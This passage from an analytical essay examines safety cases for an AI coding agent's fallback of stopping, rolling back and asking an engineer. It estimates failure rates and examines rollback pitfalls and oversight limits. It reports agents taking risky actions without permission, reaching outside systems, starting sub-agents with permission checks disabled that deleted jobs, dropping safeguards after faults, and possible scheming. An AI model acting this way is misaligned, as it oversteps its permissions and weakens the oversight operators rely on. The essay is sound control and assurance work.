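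*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes a more specific fallback claim, though for an invented company. The company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people and wants a Gemini agent to write the robots' code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm includes any death and any loss above $10 million. One supporting claim is that if RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws all the code the agent has written since the last verified version.

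The evidence for that claim would come from a drill in which staff trigger a real alarm, time the suspension, check whether the quarantine caught everything, and count false alarms. Barrett and colleagues mark this evidence as "to be gathered" and acknowledge that they haven't derived the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything. They also changed the decision that the case was meant to support, from deploying the agent to paying for more controls and more evidence.

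Papers on agent design discuss fallbacks more directly, but mostly treat them as features to build. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, borrow the operating domain and the minimal risk condition from vehicles. If conditions no longer match the agent's domain, their design restricts the agent's plan or has a person take over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says an agent outside its domain should halt, refuse or escalate, and Khan and colleagues include ways to interrupt an agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, among six basic interventions and calls it the most demanding to support. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is also the rarest in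 practice, and undoing effects outside the agent is rarer still.

### The agent and the top claim

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its software. The agent can edit files, run tests and deploy to a staging system, which is a copy of the live service where staff try out changes. Its fallback is to stop, save its state, undo its unfinished changes and ask a named engineer.

The agent does 10,000 tasks a day, and 1 per cent of them need the fallback, which makes 100 demands a day. If the fallback fails on 2 per cent of demands, it fails twice a day. If 1 per cent of those failures cause irreversible damage, the company suffers such damage about seven times a year.

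The share of tasks that need a fallback could easily be higher. *PrecogUI* (2026) reports that agents operating apps through the screen needed to recover in 12.4 to 18.6 per cent of long test tasks. Many of those recoveries may have been as simple as pressing the Back button, so not all of them are comparable to using the fallback. But if 12.4 per cent of this company's tasks needed the fallback, the company would have about 90 irreversible losses a year at the same failure rates.

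The company decides to accept less than one. Its top claim is that, while the agent works within stated limits, tasks it should have abandoned cause irreversible damage less than once a year. Kapusta and colleagues attach a similar condition to their top claim for military AI, which applies only while the system operates "within its defined scope". The limits here are:

- The agent has no internet access.
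- It can't touch the live service. An engineer reviews its changes and releases them.
- Each task runs on its own copy of the code, and no two agents share a copy.
- The staging system holds invented customer data and can't send messages outside the company.
- The snapshots needed to undo a task are stored where the agent can't change them.
- The case covers one model version, with one set of surrounding software and permissions.

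The supporting claims follow the York pattern of detection, strategy and crossing, with the first claim split in two.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: less than one irreversible loss a year | The claims below, plus trials in which the agent carries on when it should have stopped | Supportable under stated restrictions |
| 1a. Software triggers the fallback for every listed fault and forbidden step | 3,000 varied faults without a miss | Supportable now |
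| 1b. The agent recognises the other tasks it should abandon | Tests on pairs of safe and unsafe tasks from the company's own work | Unsupported |
| 2. Afterwards, the files and the staging system are as they were before the task, and can stay that way until somebody answers | Comparisons before and after each fallback, and a list of how to reverse every tool's effects | Supportable under stated restrictions |
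| 3. The agent can reach that state from any point, and return to work, without losing anything or skipping a check | Interruptions at every step, drills with engineers, and checks on restarted tasks | Supportable under stated restrictions |

### Recognising when to stop

By the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 demands without a failure to show that its fallback fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. That takes 30 days at this volume. If 1 per cent of failures were still irreversible, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one irreversible failure about every three years.

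The agent has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on 2 per cent of demands, it will fail about 60 times in those 30 days. Even with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it has only a 74 per cent chance of finishing without a failure.

Most of the 2 per cent may come from demands that depend on the agent's judgement. Suppose software can check for 90 of the day's 100 demands, such as a crashed tool or a missing file, and misses 1 in 1,000 of them. The other ten depend on the agent's judgement, such as a ticket that contradicts the code, and the agent misses a fifth of them, roughly as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the AgentAbstain tests. The software then causes 0.09 failures a day and the agent causes two, so making the software ten times more reliable would barely change the total. Even if software could check for nine of those ten, the fallback would still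 fail on 0.3 per cent of demands, three times the limit.

Telling the agent that it may quit would probably help, as it did for most models in the quitting experiment, but nobody has shown that it brings a model's failure rate close to 1 in 1,000. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took some risky actions in coding tasks without asking permission. Claim 1b is therefore unsupported, so the company has to defend its top claim without it.

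The argument can rely on limiting the damage from a missed demand, where the agent carries on with a task it should have abandoned. Two misses a day make about 730 a year, so the top claim holds if fewer than 1 miss in 730 causes irreversible damage. The developers can test this by switching off the fallback, letting the agent carry on with such tasks, and then trying to restore everything. About 2,200 such trials without an irreversible loss would support the claim. The trials have to run on a faithful copy of the company's systems, because the most likely causes of a loss are setup mistakes, such as a staging system that still shares a database with the live one.

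A new model version restarts the count, unless the developers can argue that it is equivalent to the old one. Equivalence is fairly easy to argue for claim 1a, because the software that notices a crashed tool doesn't change with the model. The developers should repeat the trials with the fallback switched off, because a new model may do different damage when it carries on. At RobotCorp, an updated agent may only propose changes until it has passed its tests again. If the model's developer released a version every two months and each count took 30 days of live work, the agent would be restricted to proposing changes about half the time, unless RobotCorp used created demands instead.

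### Returning to where the task began

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing a change exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside must have seen or acted on the change. The company's limits are meant to satisfy all three.

Even so, undoing an agent's work can fail. Programmers track versions of their code with software called Git, which makes most edits easy to reverse. But Waghmare and Sufi found that if an agent saves its work in Git halfway through merging two versions, the documented way to undo this doesn't restore the unfinished merge. The developers can look for cases like this by interrupting the agent during every kind of Git operation. Waghmare and Sufi also tested a way to restore a file without erasing a colleague's later edits. It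 kept edits to other paragraphs, and didn't go ahead when the edits overlapped. Giving each task its own copy of the code avoids conflicts with a colleague's edits altogether.

The list of how to reverse each tool's effects is also hard to get right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools with AI help. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI help, he agreed with the draft on only 75 and rated 67 of the others less reversible. The company should therefore test each entry and treat any untested tool as irreversible. This is manageable because its agent probably needs only a few dozen tools.

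### Asking the engineer and starting again

The fallback saves the agent's state and undoes its changes, and these two steps can conflict. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malware from a company's code and then scans the code. If a rollback restores the old code but the agent keeps its memory of the clean scan, the agent may release the malware as verified. The saved state should therefore be for the engineer to read. When the engineer lets the task continue, a fresh session should start from the restored files and repeat every check. This also matters for claim 3 because the fault-injection study found that agents sometimes drop a safeguard after a fault.

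Relying on one named engineer is a weak point because the workload is too large for one person. At five minutes each, 100 requests a day take more than eight hours. If the agent also stops needlessly on 1 per cent of its other tasks, that adds 99 requests and nearly doubles the work. The company needs a rota of at least three engineers, with each request assigned to one of them so that somebody is responsible for it.

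Slow answers do little harm under these limits, because the agent has undone its changes and only the task itself is delayed. Wrong answers are a bigger problem, so claim 3 shouldn't depend on the engineers being right. Under the limits, an engineer's approval lets the agent resume work on its own copy but can't give it access to anything new.

### Removing one restriction at a time

If the agent has open internet access, claim 2 fails first. The agent can publish code, send data or sign up for services before anything triggers the fallback, which breaks the condition that nobody outside has seen the change. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, models that reached the internet by mistake got into other organisations' systems, and a rollback can't reverse that.

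*Parallax* (2026) recommends that a person approve every irreversible action outside the company, but this could produce too many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied a similar rule to recorded runs of other agents. Once an agent had read any data, it needed approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. The rule would have paused all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. But it would also have required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. At that rate, this company's engineers would get nearly 16,000 requests a day. Letting the agent read, but not write to, a short list of permitted sites is a more realistic way to relax the restriction.

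Claim 3 is the first to fail when the agent has access to the live service. The company can usually restore the old version, so the end state may still be acceptable, but customers use the faulty version in the meantime. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recounts how a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. If the losses built up evenly, the firm would still have lost about $50 million with a fallback that finished within five minutes.

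Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, warn that a shutdown can be dangerous in the wrong situation. For example, a coding agent that stops halfway through a release may leave half the company's servers on the new version and half on the old. The company could reduce both risks by releasing each change to 1 per cent of customers first, but it would then need a new argument about how much harm those customers may suffer before the fallback finishes.

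If many agents work together, claim 1 is the first to fail, including the part that software could previously support. One agent may tell another that the tests have passed when they passed on an older version. The second agent has every input it needs, so no check stops it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats messages and delegated tasks between agents as part of the operating domain, so the developers would also have to list what can go wrong with those.

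The triggers may also not apply to every agent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, describes an agent that an employee had given an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It discovered the deletion only because the jobs were missing.

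Claim 2 would soon fail as well, since undoing one agent's changes can break work that other agents have built on them. The count of clean demands also becomes less reliable, because one broken test can mislead 50 agents at once. Bensalem and colleagues list groups of agents and estimates from dependent runs among the unsolved problems.

### Whether the comparison with vehicles is misleading

A sceptic could accept this whole argument and say it shows why the comparison with vehicles is misleading. The argument worked only where the developers replaced the agent's judgement with ordinary software and kept the agent away from anything it couldn't undo. Database engineers could have recommended the same precautions without the comparison. The claim specific to AI agents, that they recognise for themselves when to stop, is marked unsupported, and methods from vehicles didn't help to support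 it.

The sceptic could add that this is no accident, because a car's braking distance obeys the same physics after a software update, and a lidar doesn't recognise tests or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a file, as a coding agent might. Writing in 2022, Adler and Klaes note that the strictest safety functions in industry are allowed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times they're needed, while learned classifiers typically got between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong. Car makers can also expect suppliers to state the conditions under which a part is safe. Barrett and colleagues say frontier AI developers don't provide safety cases that their customers can build on in this way. On this view, calling the company's document a "safety case" gives it a reputation that other industries earned with evidence the company doesn't have.

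Feakins and colleagues argue that if frontier AI developers leave out the methods that safety engineers use, the record of safety cases in other fields is no reason to adopt safety cases for AI. They conclude that developers should use more of those methods, starting with an analysis of hazards during design, instead of testing a finished model and arguing that nothing bad happened. In the coding example, the argument depended mostly on the limits, and the company could choose them only by asking early which actions it couldn't undo.

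Vehicles are also more complicated than the sceptic suggests. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes partly because their software failed to recognise construction zones, which is a problem of judgement much like a coding agent's. The vehicle pattern did help with claim 1b, by separating it from the rest. Without that separation, a company would have known only that its fallback failed on 2 per cent of demands, and might have spent a year improving software checks that caused less than a twentieth of the failures.

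The sceptic is largely right about measured failure rates, though. A brake failure rate should still be useful next year, but a measurement of how often an agent notices a contradictory ticket may be of little use after the next model update. The comparison with brakes is safest for the parts of a fallback that don't depend on the model. A company that reports one failure rate for the whole fallback should also say how much of the fallback depends on the agent's judgement.
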